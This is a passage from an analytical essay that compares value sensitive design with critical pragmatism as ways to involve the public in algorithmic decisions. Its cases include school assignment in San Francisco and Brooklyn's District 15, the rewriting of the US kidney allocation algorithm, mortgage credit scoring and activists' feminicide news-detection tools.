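In 2023 Meta and Stanford University used similar methods for an online discussion of how AI chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Moderation software managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet participants to speak. The software can stop one person from dominating a group, but it doesn't change who sets the topic.

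Payment, childcare and interpreters remove obstacles that an online meeting leaves in place. A parent with two small children, for example, may be no freer to talk on a laptop than in a hall. But organisers should probably combine this help with direct invitations, since online access changed the mix of speakers so little. Interpreters are necessary in any case for people who couldn't otherwise follow the discussion.

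### What practice stories can show

The evidence for Forester's own methods comes largely from practice stories. He defends the use of stories by distinguishing knowledge that can be tested, such as how much load a beam will bear, from skills such as listening. He argues that listening is more like riding a bicycle, and that people learn it better from examples than from general rules. In one of his examples, an architect watched hospital staff in Philadelphia place chips on a plastic model of their new building. The architect realised that the staff were negotiating with one another, and that the job at that moment was to help them do it.

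Another architect could read this story and try the same thing. But they couldn't learn from it how often a model helps people negotiate, or whether the hospital was any better for it. Readers also don't hear from any cleaner who may have stood at the back while the surgeons moved the chips. Forester usually leaves the interviewer's questions out of published profiles to preserve the speaker's voice, but this makes it harder to see when an interviewer has prompted an answer.

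Success stories can be particularly misleading without a comparison. If 60 of 100 disputes began with a shared meal, and mediators reached agreement in 15 of those 60 and in 10 of the other 40, the success rate would be 25 per cent with or without a meal. But a researcher who interviewed only the 25 successful mediators would hear about a meal from 15 of them, and might well conclude that meals help.

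Forester has also looked for accounts of failure. Campbell, Forester and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Learn from Our Mistakes?*, asked practitioners on several continents to describe their mistakes, and observed that people commonly blame others when a plan goes wrong. One contributor, Khairul Anwar, worked for Singapore's government on two programmes to attract private investment in Asian infrastructure. The first had trouble finding suitable projects, but the second, which began two years later, had a good number of them listed within about six months. Anwar attributes much of the difference to support from senior managers at the second programme's partner organisation.

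This story is better evidence than most because it compares a disappointing programme with a more successful one. But the second programme also had a well-connected leader and a team that had learned from the first, so senior support may explain only part of the difference. Anwar's employer interviewed everyone who had worked on the programmes, which makes the account less likely to rest on one person's flattering memory. Interviews with the local governments would have added an outside check.

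Researchers could get stronger evidence by choosing disputes before anyone knows how they will end, interviewing the weaker side as well as the planner, and comparing similar disputes that planners handled differently. Gosciak and colleagues don't offer this kind of test for algorithms. They call their paper intentionally theoretical, and their case studies explore how critical pragmatism might have improved projects that others had already carried out.

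### When to meet and when to ask in private

Open meetings are best at correcting claims that persist because nobody challenges them. If a manager says that the fraud software is only advisory, a caseworker can reply that staff must justify in writing every flag they ignore. An interviewer who spoke to the two separately might never compare their statements. People at a meeting can also propose an option that no survey listed, or find a way to trade things they value differently.

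Open meetings give extra weight to people with time, confidence and a clear personal stake. They can also force claimants to reveal to their neighbours that they receive benefits. Officials make the imbalance worse when they treat the views expressed at a meeting as the public's view. In *Five generations of theory–practice tensions*, Forester (2019) warns of "deliberative malpractices".

Surveys are better than open meetings for finding out how common a view is, if they include enough people from each affected group. Researchers can compare the people who answered a survey with everyone they asked, but they can't do this for an open meeting because there is no list of who stayed away. Confidential interviews are better for hearing about undeclared earnings, fear of a caseworker or anything else that would be risky to say in public, although, like surveys, they don't make a manager respond.

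The benefits office could therefore start with interviews by an outsider and a survey of at least 100 claimants. It could then hold a meeting at which managers had to respond to the findings, so that people could discuss the problem without any claimant having to tell a personal story in public. If most surveyed claimants strongly opposed an option that everyone at the meeting supported, the office should find out who had stayed away or kept quiet before announcing an agreement.

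## School assignment examined from both sides

Researchers have used value sensitive design to study how San Francisco assigns children to schools, and a planning firm in Brooklyn ran the kind of public process that critical pragmatists recommend. School assignment is therefore the one kind of algorithmic system to which people have applied both approaches, though in different cities and for different purposes.

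### How deferred acceptance works

New York City assigns children to middle and high schools with an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each student lists schools in order of preference, and each school ranks students by rules such as grades, location or family income. The computer then works through the lists in rounds:

1. Every student applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the highest-ranked applicants it has room for and rejects the rest.
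3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list.
4. Each school compares its new applicants with those it was keeping, keeps the highest-ranked and rejects the rest.
5. When no rejected student has a school left to try, the provisional places become final.

Suppose Hill School and Lake School each have one place left, and Park School has plenty. Ana (average grade 92) and Ben (88) both list Hill, then Lake, then Park. Cara (80) lists Lake, then Hill, then Park. If the schools rank students by grades, Hill keeps Ana and rejects Ben, while Lake keeps Cara. Ben then applies to Lake, which drops Cara because Ben's grades are higher. Cara applies to Hill, which keeps Ana, so Cara ends up at Park.

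Now suppose the schools give priority to students from low-income families and use grades only to break ties. Only Ben qualifies, so Hill keeps him and rejects Ana, who then takes Cara's place at Lake. Ana and Ben have swapped schools. The students' lists and the matching procedure haven't changed, so whoever set the priorities decided whether Ana or Ben would go to Hill.

Because no place is final until the end, Ben lost nothing by trying Hill first. When Hill rejected him in the first example, Lake considered him on equal terms with Cara, who had listed Lake first. Students therefore can't gain by hiding their real favourite if they can list as many schools as they like. Economists call such a procedure strategy-proof.

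### Four values and the assumptions behind them

San Francisco introduced its current school assignment system in 2011. Families can list any elementary school in the city, and the district gives priority to siblings of current pupils and to children from areas with the lowest test scores. The district wanted to reverse racial isolation, give families equitable access to good schools and make the process transparent. By 2018 its schools had become more segregated.

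Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, used VSD to find out why. For the conceptual investigation, they read district policies and economists' work on matching, and grouped the district's goals into four values. For the empirical investigation, they interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 posts from 12 Reddit discussions and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. They found that each value depended on an assumption that didn't hold.

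| District's value | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, predictability and simplicity | Families will understand and accept an explanation of the algorithm | Parents struggled to find clear information, and some tried to game the system |
| Equity and diversity | All families can take part equally | Time, language, money and transport limited some families' choices |
| Good schools everywhere | Competition for applicants will improve weaker schools | Parents relied on reputation and stereotypes, and weaker schools lacked the resources to compete |
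| Community and continuity | Schools have room for siblings and local children | Popular schools couldn't take every child who lived nearby |

None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. People called it "the lottery", although it used random numbers only to break ties, and one parent said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Another had heard from some parents that it was best to list many schools and from others that listing only two would improve the odds. San Francisco's algorithm is also strategy-proof, so a short list wouldn't have helped and would have made the child more likely to get none of the listed schools.

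The application data show why a single measure of success can mislead. Among children given priority because of where they lived, 96 per cent got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 per cent at the schools other children enrolled in. The priority did help, because the average at these children's neighbourhood schools was only 32 per cent. But it couldn't help a family without a car reach a better school across the city, or make a child feel welcome there.

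The algorithm also couldn't integrate the schools because it gives families the schools they ask for where possible, and their choices were already divided by race and income. If almost no low-income families list a popular school, giving them priority there will hardly change who attends.

The families whom the district most wanted to help are largely missing from the interviews. Of the 12 parents who gave their background, one had a low income and none was Black, and every household included someone with a degree. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to recruiting through online parents' groups. The application data cover a much wider range of families, but they record choices without reasons. The researchers therefore couldn't say whether low-income parents chose weaker schools because of the journey, because they wanted to be among similar families, or because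 they lacked information.

They also started from the district's values (its project values, in VSD's terms) and tested whether the system served them, leaving a detailed study of families' own values for later. Their evidence can show that the district failed by its own standards, but not that parents would have chosen those standards.

### A value choice inside the matching

San Francisco uses a variant of the Top Trading Cycles algorithm, which lets students trade priorities. Suppose Dina has top priority at Lake but prefers Hill, and Eli has top priority at Hill but prefers Lake. The algorithm swaps them, so both get their first choice. It does this even if Farah also wants Hill and has higher priority there than Dina.

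Deferred acceptance would not allow the swap. Hill would keep Farah at first and reject Dina, who would then take Lake from Eli. Eli would go to Hill and push out Farah. Dina and Eli would each get their second choice, and Farah still wouldn't get into Hill. But no student could complain that a school had rejected them for someone with lower priority.

A district that regards priorities as entitlements has reason to use deferred acceptance, while one that mainly wants to satisfy families might prefer trading. So the choice of matching procedure isn't entirely neutral, though the priorities usually matter more to who gets in. Both procedures also rest on the assumption that the best result gives students the schools they want, which may conflict with a district's goal of integration. VSD's technical investigations are well suited to finding assumptions like these. People at a public meeting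 could discuss them, but only once someone had noticed them.

### San Francisco's long replacement

The San Francisco Board of Education voted unanimously in December 2018 to develop a new system. Robertson and colleagues held their interviews in 2020, so their study helps explain the decision but didn't cause it.

Gosciak and colleagues say that San Francisco's approach lacked "any deliberative or in-depth public engagement process", and that a critical pragmatist approach could have reduced the problems with information and trust. This criticism may be fair to the 2011 design, but it overlooks what the district did next. The San Francisco Unified School District's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023) lists 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops, 4 online information sessions and dozens of other conversations with families and community groups. Stanford researchers also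 simulated the effects of different policies. In December 2020 the board adopted a system that would have limited families to schools within a zone.

The district worked on the zones for years but never put them into practice. It announced in *April 2025 Update* (2025) that "district circumstances" prevented the planned start in 2026–27, and it kept citywide choice.

On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for a different replacement, which would guarantee every family a place at an elementary school near home and still let families apply to citywide programmes, such as language programmes. According to SFUSD (2026), the vote sets a direction, the board will take its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will begin with the 2028–29 school year. The system that the board decided in 2018 to replace is therefore still in use.

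The board chose the less popular of two options. In *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, Maxwell (2026) reports a district survey with nearly 3,000 respondents. Seventy-two per cent said a neighbourhood place with the option of applying to any other school would meet their needs, and 48 per cent said the same of the plan the board chose. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent found both plans acceptable (72 + 48 − 100). A designer using value dams and flows would also need to know how many people strongly opposed each plan, which the figures don't show.

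People on both sides appealed to equity. Some parents feared that the plan would trap lower-income families and residents of the city's southeast in weaker schools. Board members replied that free choice helps families who have time to learn how to use the system, and takes pupils and money away from the schools they leave. A survey that asks whether a plan meets a family's needs can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't measure how each family's choice affects other people's schools. Neighbourhood assignment could also produce segregated schools in a city with segregated neighbourhoods. The plan's fairness will depend heavily on whether the district invests in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved, as it says it will.

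### New York's match and the District 15 plan

Until New York adopted deferred acceptance in 2003, almost a third of students applying to its high schools didn't get a place at any school they had chosen. Gosciak and colleagues credit the new algorithm with leaving fewer students unmatched and giving more students their first choice. But selective schools still ranked applicants by "screens" such as test scores and grades, and the algorithm applied those rankings unchanged.

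District 15 in Brooklyn includes wealthy Park Slope and much poorer parts of Sunset Park. Its middle schools began using screens in the early 2000s, partly to attract middle-class families and make the schools more diverse. By 2017 the screens were contributing to segregation. Parents and other local advocates had campaigned on the problem for years, and the city's education department agreed to a public planning process.

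The *D15 Diversity Plan* (2018) by WXY Studio, the planning firm that ran the process, describes four large public events, more than 80 smaller meetings and a survey. The organisers provided childcare, food, transit passes and translation. A working group of students, parents, teachers, principals, officials and community organisations wrote the recommendations. The education department took part but let the group decide what to recommend.

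People at the meetings raised problems that a ranked list of schools couldn't record. Black students sometimes faced harassment on the way to school, and some Latino parents felt unwelcome on school tours. People from every neighbourhood supported priority for low-income students and English learners, and many wanted to keep the right to choose a school. They disagreed sharply about screens, which some saw as a fair reward for hard work and others as a barrier.

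Even with the food and childcare, wealthier and whiter areas were over-represented at the large events and in the survey. The organisers responded by holding targeted meetings and giving more weight to survey answers from under-represented areas. Weighting can change which side has the majority. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 responses come from wealthier areas, where 40 per cent oppose screens, and 200 come from Sunset Park, where 80 per cent do. Overall, 48 per cent of respondents are opposed. If the wealthier areas and Sunset Park each have half of the district's families, the weighted figure is 60 per cent. In the real survey, respondents from Sunset Park clearly opposed screens, unlike respondents overall.

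The working group recommended removing every screen and keeping school choice. Low-income students, students learning English and students living in temporary housing would get priority for 52 per cent of places at each middle school, which matched the share of low-income students in the district. A lottery would decide between students with the same priority. The education department accepted all but four of the plan's 64 recommendations. According to WNYC's *Brooklyn Families Adjust to Changes in Middle School Admissions Process*, one of those four was busing across the district, which would have helped with the kind of transport problem that parents described in San Francisco.

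Gosciak and colleagues point out that the plan had "nothing to do with the DA algorithm". It changed the admissions policy, much as the district in the example changed its priorities but not the matching procedure.

### What changed in Brooklyn

The schools' intake changed quickly. Chalkbeat (2022), an education news site, reports that economic segregation among District 15's sixth-graders fell by 55 per cent in the first year and racial segregation by 38 per cent. At one school, M.S. 442, the share of offers that went to students in the priority group rose from 16 to 52 per cent.

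The fullest later assessment is WXY Studio's *District 15 Diversity Plan Evaluation & Reflection* (2024). Before the plan, the district's middle schools were the second most socioeconomically segregated of the city's 32 districts, and by 2022–23 they ranked 19th. The district's elementary schools, which the plan didn't cover, were still the most segregated in the city. The share of students who got their first choice rose from 52 to 83 per cent among priority students and from 45 to 46 per cent among everyone else.

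WXY Studio evaluated a process it had run itself, so independent evidence is especially useful. In *Integrating New York City Schools*, the economist Clémence Idoux (2022) studied two local admissions reforms by comparing the change in places that adopted a reform with the change in places that didn't (a difference-in-differences analysis). The reforms reduced segregation, but more white and high-income students left the public schools. The New York City Comptroller's *Testimony to the City Council Education Committee* cites this study for falls of 27 per cent in economic segregation and 14 per cent in racial segregation in District 15 between 2015 and 2021. These falls are much smaller than the first-year figures, perhaps partly because they cover whole middle schools and not just the first new intake.

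The effect on learning is less clear. *National School Choice Week*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that District 15 students received 212 offers from New York's selective specialized high schools in the last class under the old rules and 168 in the class of 2022, which was only 22 students smaller. WXY Studio compared District 15 students with similar students elsewhere in the city, which better accounts for the pandemic, and found that those who took the entrance test still did better than their peers. On state maths tests, priority students' lead over similar students grew from 4 to 7 per cent, while the lead for the district as a whole fell from 8 to 7 per cent. Students without priority therefore probably lost some of their lead.

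None of this isolates the effect of deliberation. If the mayor had imposed the same priorities without holding any workshops, the match would have produced much the same intake from the same applications. The meetings may have made the plan fairer, easier to pass or harder to reverse. To test that, researchers would need to compare District 15 with similar districts that adopted similar rules without holding such meetings.

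### The approaches stage by stage

Gosciak and colleagues call the two approaches complementary but give VSD only a few sentences, so a detailed comparison has to draw mostly on the two cities and on each approach's own literature.

| Stage | Value sensitive design | Critical pragmatism |
|---|---|---|
| Naming stakeholders | List everyone the system affects and justify omissions | Notice who is missing from the discussion and bring them in |
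| Learning values | Use interviews, surveys and records of behaviour | Listen as people answer one another |
| Settling conflict | Look for a design that few people strongly oppose | Negotiate a package that opponents can accept |
| Handling power | Protect weaker groups through the choice of stakeholders and project values | Expect power to distort the discussion and plan for it |
| Knowing when to stop | Aim for progress and keep checking the system in use | Act, see what happens and reframe the problem |

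VSD is more thorough at naming stakeholders. A full list for San Francisco would include teachers and pupils at the schools that other families avoid, who are indirect stakeholders because those families' choices affect them. Board members made this group central to their argument in 2026, but a survey of what families need would easily miss it. A meeting can miss it too, because people seldom come to speak about an effect they haven't noticed. Critical pragmatism is better at bringing the listed stakeholders into the discussion. District 15's working group included students and parents alongside principals and officials, whereas the San Francisco researchers interviewed only parents.

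A district needs both kinds of evidence to learn what its stakeholders value. No parent at a meeting could have calculated the 12-point gap between the schools that priority children and other children attended. But the San Francisco researchers couldn't fully explain that gap from their data, and smaller meetings in Spanish and Mandarin, like District 15's, would have been a good place to ask about it. VSD's private interviews could also have reached those families if the researchers had recruited differently, so the weakness was in the sample, not the method.

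Value dams and flows might not have settled the dispute over screens. Suppose 30 per cent of District 15's parents strongly opposed keeping screens and 25 per cent strongly opposed removing them. At the usual threshold of 7 to 10 per cent, the procedure would reject both options. A designer would have to look for a third, such as keeping screens for a few places at each school, which might also fail. The working group instead combined a disputed change with two things that had broad support, school choice and priority for disadvantaged students. That resembles one of Forester's working agreements, except that people who wanted screens didn't get any. Even after deliberating, the group had to make a decision that some people opposed.

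District 15 handled power better than most public processes do, but good meetings were not enough. The organisers also had to weight the survey responses to correct an imbalance, a statistical technique that a value sensitive designer could equally have used. Critical pragmatism's contribution was the advice to expect the imbalance and look for it. Without the weighting and the targeted meetings, the group could have mistaken the overall response for the community's view and kept some admissions screens.

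Neither approach has a firm rule for when to stop. The District 15 plan included one. It set a target range for the share of low-income students at each school, and if any school was outside the range after four years, the district would start another round of community planning. By 2022–23, 10 of the 12 middle schools were within the range the district was then using for priority students, and two in Sunset Park were not. Research projects led by local parents had found that families wanted good middle schools close to home, and the district planned a new dual-language school in Sunset Park. A critical pragmatist would then ask whether the target still described what those families needed. A value sensitive designer would add that integration was a project value, and that if the district abandoned it, it should do so openly.

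San Francisco shows the harm of having no such rule. The district held workshops, adopted a policy, drew up zones, dropped them and began again, while a new group of kindergartners went through the old system each year.

### What critical pragmatism takes, adds and drops

Forester didn't develop critical pragmatism from VSD, but a team using the two together can borrow from VSD. Its most useful contributions would be the list of indirect stakeholders, confidential interviews and the practice of tracing a value to a particular feature of the system. Robertson and colleagues traced a value well when they connected the promise of equity to the assumption that every family can use its choices.

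Critical pragmatism adds a way for people to reach a decision after researchers have found the conflict. It also makes practical arrangements, such as childcare and the order of an agenda, part of the designer's job. The two approaches differ partly in emphasis, since Robertson and colleagues also recommended that stakeholders deliberate about trade-offs, with safeguards against powerful groups, and wanted designers to accept that people may refuse an algorithm altogether. But they made these recommendations at the end of a study in which parents never met to discuss anything, and VSD provided no detailed method for carrying them out.

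A team that used only critical pragmatism would lose VSD's technical investigations and its starting list of values. It could hold well-run meetings about fairness without anyone asking whether the matching procedure should let students trade priorities. It would also have fewer grounds for challenging a bad decision. If District 15's working group had voted to keep every screen, a value sensitive designer could have objected that the project had publicly committed itself to integration. A critical pragmatist could have asked who was absent and whether someone had misled the group, but might have had no further objection if the answers were satisfactory.

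The two approaches therefore complement each other in most of the work, but they can still give different advice about whether to accept a result. San Francisco could use both before its vote in April 2027. District staff still have to draw attendance boundaries and choose tiebreakers, and they have promised to hold meetings with families in many languages. They could first simulate several maps to see which children each map would leave with a weaker school, then take the results to the affected neighbourhoods while the boundaries can still be changed.

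## Who controls the algorithm, and whether deliberation can reach them

San Francisco's school board can vote to replace the city's student assignment system, but a data scientist at a bank usually can't change its lending rules, even after listening carefully to applicants. Value sensitive design mostly advises design teams, and Gosciak and colleagues write mainly for data scientists and engineers, although they accept that some of their recommendations need an institution's support. Neither kind of advice will achieve much if the institution has no reason to act on what people tell it.

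### Rewriting the kidney algorithm

The United States uses an algorithm to match kidneys from dead donors to patients. It weighs medical and ethical factors as well as waiting time. Around 2020, it handled about 15,000 transplants a year, and more than 100,000 people were waiting. David Robinson's 2022 book *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation) and his talk for the research institute Data & Society describe how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the algorithm between 2004 and 2014.

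Doctors had shared such decisions with the public before. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had four dialysis machines, which clean the blood when the kidneys fail, and far more patients than the machines could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee of laypeople chose among the eligible patients. The committee seems to have favoured men who earned a living and supported families. Robinson still finds the arrangement honest because it treated the choice as an ethical one, but the committee's record also shows that laypeople can decide unfairly.

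In 1984 Congress called for a national computer system to match organs with patients according to medical criteria. A panel on how the algorithm should set priorities then said that "a broadly representative group" should develop the criteria. Under the transplant network's bylaws, patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm. The network publishes its rules and invites comments on changes. A separate non-profit, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the results and simulates proposed rules.

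The old rules often gave a young donor's kidney to an elderly patient, while younger patients received kidneys from older donors and later needed another transplant. One proposal was to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life. Suppose a 25-year-old would live 40 more years with a transplant and 22 without, while a 65-year-old would live 12 with one and 7 without. The younger patient would gain 18 years and the older one 5, so the younger patient would get the kidney even if the older one had waited much longer.

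Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected to the proposal at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. He was the first speaker that day without a medical degree or a doctorate. People with this disease know years ahead that their kidneys will fail, and Grawe argued that the proposal would punish those who had looked after themselves well enough not to need a transplant until late in life.

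The registry's simulation showed that the proposal would triple the share of transplants going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. Grawe's speech explained why older patients might call this unfair, which the simulation did not show. The committees rejected the proposal.

The next proposal reserved the best 20 per cent of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest by age. Donor and recipient would be no more than 15 years apart, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The government argued that age matching would break the law against age discrimination in federally funded programmes. Even if everyone at the meetings had supported it, they couldn't have adopted it without a change in the law or in the government's view of the law.

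The version that took effect in December 2014 dropped age matching and allocated most of the remaining kidneys mainly by waiting time. It also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis. Previously, time counted only from the day a patient joined the list, which favored people with good access to doctors. A patient who began dialysis in 2010 but joined the list in 2013 would have five years of credit in 2015 instead of two.

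### What changed for patients

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the transplant network, compared the year before the change with the year after. This table shows UNOS's figures for the number of transplants for each year a patient spent actively waiting.

| Patient's age | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 35–49 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50–64 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 65 and over | 0.21 | 0.17 |

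The share of transplants going to patients aged 50 and over fell from about 63 per cent to about 55 per cent, far less than it would have fallen under the proposal that Grawe opposed.

Medical Xpress' *Racial disparities in kidney transplantation rates eased by new allocation system* (2016) reports a study in which transplant rates rose by 19 per cent for Black patients and 13 per cent for Hispanic patients. Taylor Melanson and colleagues at Emory University studied 179,071 waiting-list records and, according to HealthDay (2017), found that the gaps in monthly transplant rates narrowed by 0.29 and 0.24 percentage points.

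UNOS's *Odds for receiving a kidney transplant now equal* went further and reported that the imbalance between the groups had disappeared. Whether it has depends on whom researchers compare and what they adjust for. *Structural Barriers Underlying Kidney and Liver Transplant Inequity in Hispanic Americans*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 290,763 candidates from 2015 to 2023. After adjustment, Latino candidates received kidneys from dead donors at about 73 per cent of the rate for white candidates.

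The 2014 rule may also have helped Black patients less than these studies suggest. Scientific American's *Racial Gap in Kidney Transplants Combated by Policy Changes* describes an analysis in which the gap between Black and white patients on the list had already closed in 2010. By then, regulators had dropped some biological matching requirements that tended to pair donors and patients of the same race.

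The new rule also had medical drawbacks. Kidneys spent longer on ice before surgery, and more transplants failed, according to Pacific Standard's *The Algorithm Change That Closed a Race-Based Medical Disparity*. Hospitals also discarded slightly more kidneys.

### The question nobody reopened

In ten years of debate, people hardly discussed geography. The network offered organs first within fixed zones, and a patient's zone affected the chance of a transplant more than any other factor that should have been irrelevant. Typical waits for a kidney were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. Wealthy patients could register in several zones and fly to whichever had an organ first.

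In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from a donor just across the river in New Jersey might go to a less urgent patient there. Within days, the network replaced the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital. In December 2019 it adopted a similar change for kidneys, with a 250-mile radius, according to *United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) Database Analysis of Factors*.

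A value sensitive designer might have caught this problem earlier by examining the assumptions behind each rule in the software. But Robinson says nobody had the political will to reconsider the zones, so pointing out the problem might not have been enough.

The algorithm has continued to change. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that in October 2024 the network stopped counting a donor's Black race or hepatitis C infection in its score for kidney quality.

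In Robinson's account, ten years of argument wore the participants down until they accepted a compromise they had helped to make, though he doesn't claim they reached consensus. They also changed their minds about what was reasonable, which a survey at the start could not have recorded. This is good evidence that deliberation can shape an important algorithm, but weaker evidence that the result was fair to people who didn't take part. Many patients with poor access to healthcare never join the waiting list for a kidney, so the new formula can't help them.

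### Mortgages and one-way comment

American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or gender and requires them to disclose data on their decisions. But many lenders follow federal guidelines on credit scores to get the government's funding guarantees, so a bank's data scientists could build a fairer model and find that it changed very little. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that much of the problem is political. They cite an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found racial disparities in mortgage approvals even after controlling for many possible explanations, and which criticised the outdated "Classic FICO" credit score.

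The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency invite written comments on proposed rules, then change them, withdraw them or adopt them as proposed. A tenant who wanted a score to count ten years of rent and a bank that distrusted landlords' records would each write to the agency, so neither would have to answer the other.

Gosciak and colleagues want the housing agency to develop the listening sessions it proposed in 2023. Trade associations for bankers, mortgage lenders and credit unions would attend alongside community groups, and organisers would reduce barriers to attending. Over time, participants might come to trust each other and find shared priorities. Gosciak and colleagues suggest this process might have led lenders to accept simple improvements, such as counting rent, sooner.

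That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and lenders have less reason to compromise than the people who rewrote the kidney rules. A lender content with the old score gains from every year of delay. Trade associations can also pay staff to attend every session, while families refused a mortgage seldom have an association. Reserving seats for these families would help only if the agency also had to explain publicly why it rejected their proposals.

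The two sides would also need figures they both trusted, which came from a registry in the kidney debate. An independent analyst could test a score that counts rent on 10,000 past applications and publish how many decisions would change for each group. Banks have no repayment records for people they refused, so this test could not show whether those people would have repaid. To find out, lenders and community groups might then agree to try the score on a limited number of new loans.

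Federal policy did change in 2025, when VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO's score, was approved for use in mortgages, the Wall Street Journal reported. VantageScore 4.0 can count rent if it appears in a borrower's credit file. This could help the tenant with ten years of payments, but only if the landlord reports them and the lender chooses the newer score, and the tenant controls neither decision.

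### Activists who kept the final decision

Feminicide is the killing of women because of their gender. The word also draws attention to the state's role in letting such killings continue. Official figures are often poor, so activists in many countries compile their own from news reports, which means reading about violent deaths day after day. In the Data Against Feminicide project, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere worked with activists on software to help with this work.

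The researchers first considered a system that would automatically find cases, verify them and add them to a database. The activists rejected this. They told the researchers that acting as witnesses was an important part of the work, according to MIT News, so a person still decides whether each death counts as feminicide.

*News as Data for Activists* (Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues) describes the system the team built instead. Activists choose search terms, regions and news sources. A classifier trained on about 400 labelled articles estimates how likely each story is to be relevant and normally discards those scoring below 0.75. The software groups stories about the same death, so activists don't have to read about it repeatedly, and emails them the results. For one American group, it searched about 15,000 stories a day and kept roughly 140 (0.94 per cent).

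*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports an eight-week pilot with seven groups in 2021. On 74 test articles, the classifier was right 81 per cent of the time and found 93 per cent of the relevant ones. Groups that tracked all feminicides in a region found cases they would otherwise have missed.

The tools worked much less well for the three groups that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women. Some weeks these groups received no useful articles, and at other times they had to sort through many irrelevant ones. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether the tools had made the week's work easier, they gave average scores of 2.55, 2.75 and 2.83, compared with 3.86 for the other groups. The training articles may have included too few of these killings. News outlets also report them less often and may leave out the victim's race.

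Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent such failures. It did help people notice this one, because the researchers asked each group every week and could see which groups had problems that didn't show up in the overall accuracy figure. They then built specialised models, which returned a much higher share of relevant stories in early tests.

By the time Bhargava and colleagues wrote, 26 groups were using the system. But the software ran on the research team's servers and relied on an outside news archive. When the archive failed in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months. The activists, who controlled what counted as feminicide, depended on others to keep the service online.

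### Whether to bring in governments and the press

Gosciak and colleagues admire this project but note that its participants largely agreed with one another. They suggest that a critical pragmatist might have engaged more powerful or hostile parties, such as governments and news organisations. Activists can't make the police record a victim's ethnicity or stop an editor from blaming her for her own death, so changing these practices eventually requires someone to talk to the police and editors.

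The argument against including these institutions is that they are part of what the activists are documenting. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* says that state inaction and victim-blaming media coverage help make the violence possible. Many activists collect data partly to hold institutions to account. A ministry that took part in the project could press for a narrower definition of feminicide that made its record look better, and activists might have to spend their time defending cases they had already checked.

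The activists seem right to keep control of the definition. An independent count doesn't need a government's agreement, and requiring it would defeat much of the purpose. It makes more sense to negotiate over things that governments and newspapers control, such as what the police publish and how reporters describe a killing. By then the activists would have their own figures and wouldn't depend on the other side for the facts.

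A later project by several of the same researchers has moved in this direction. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, invited journalists as well as activists to help label good and bad practices in news reports about feminicide. The 79 participants, from 35 countries, disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing. National guidelines also conflict over naming victims, which honours their memory in some places and violates privacy or a cultural taboo in others.

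In response, the researchers held separate workshops in Spanish and English and revised the categories after each round. But these journalists had volunteered for a feminist project, so the workshops can't show how a hostile editor would react.

### Public participation in AI companies

Commercial AI developers own their systems and seldom have to let outsiders decide anything. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts for *Going Public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees thought participation could make AI more beneficial to society. But it was expensive, separate teams pursued it in isolation, companies had little incentive to be open about it, and participants gained no power over decisions.

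Companies have since consulted more people but kept that control. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their answers with its written rules for the models, and revised some of the rules. It also published what it changed, which is more than many consultations achieve. But OpenAI still wrote the rules and chose which revisions to accept.

Many more people influence commercial models through paid work, such as labelling posts or ranking a model's answers. Gao and colleagues point out that these workers have little control over the categories and instructions, which small groups of researchers usually write. In the feminicide workshops, participants added a category for passive wording that excuses the killer. An AI company could let its annotators propose changes in the same way, and it would probably learn where its instructions were unclear. It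 would also have to pay them for time spent discussing the work, whereas annotation companies often pay by the task.

### Conditions for reaching the owner

Deliberation is more likely to affect an algorithm if its owner has to answer to the participants. Kidney patients had this power through their seats on the board. Activists had it because the researchers needed their expertise and because activists could stop using the tool. Mortgage applicants can't easily avoid the credit system, so they would need a law or regulation that gave them similar power over lenders and agencies.

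Participants also need time to learn how a system works. Robinson read thousands of pages about kidney allocation and still needed to talk with insiders. Many kidney patients spend 12 hours a week on dialysis, often among the doctors who help make the rules, and some of the same people argued with one another for years. Few other groups have so much contact. A drawback of a long process is that the old rules stay in force, as the kidney rules did while people debated. A system's owner could reduce this problem by correcting undisputed faults early and leaving the harder questions for later.

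Deliberation must also happen while the decision is still open. Activists could refuse full automation because nobody had built it yet, but a federal agency's staff may have spent years on a draft rule before publishing it. Owners should therefore say at the start which choices people can change, including whether to use an algorithm at all, and which the law or an existing contract has already settled. People should also be able to question that list, as the kidney zones show.

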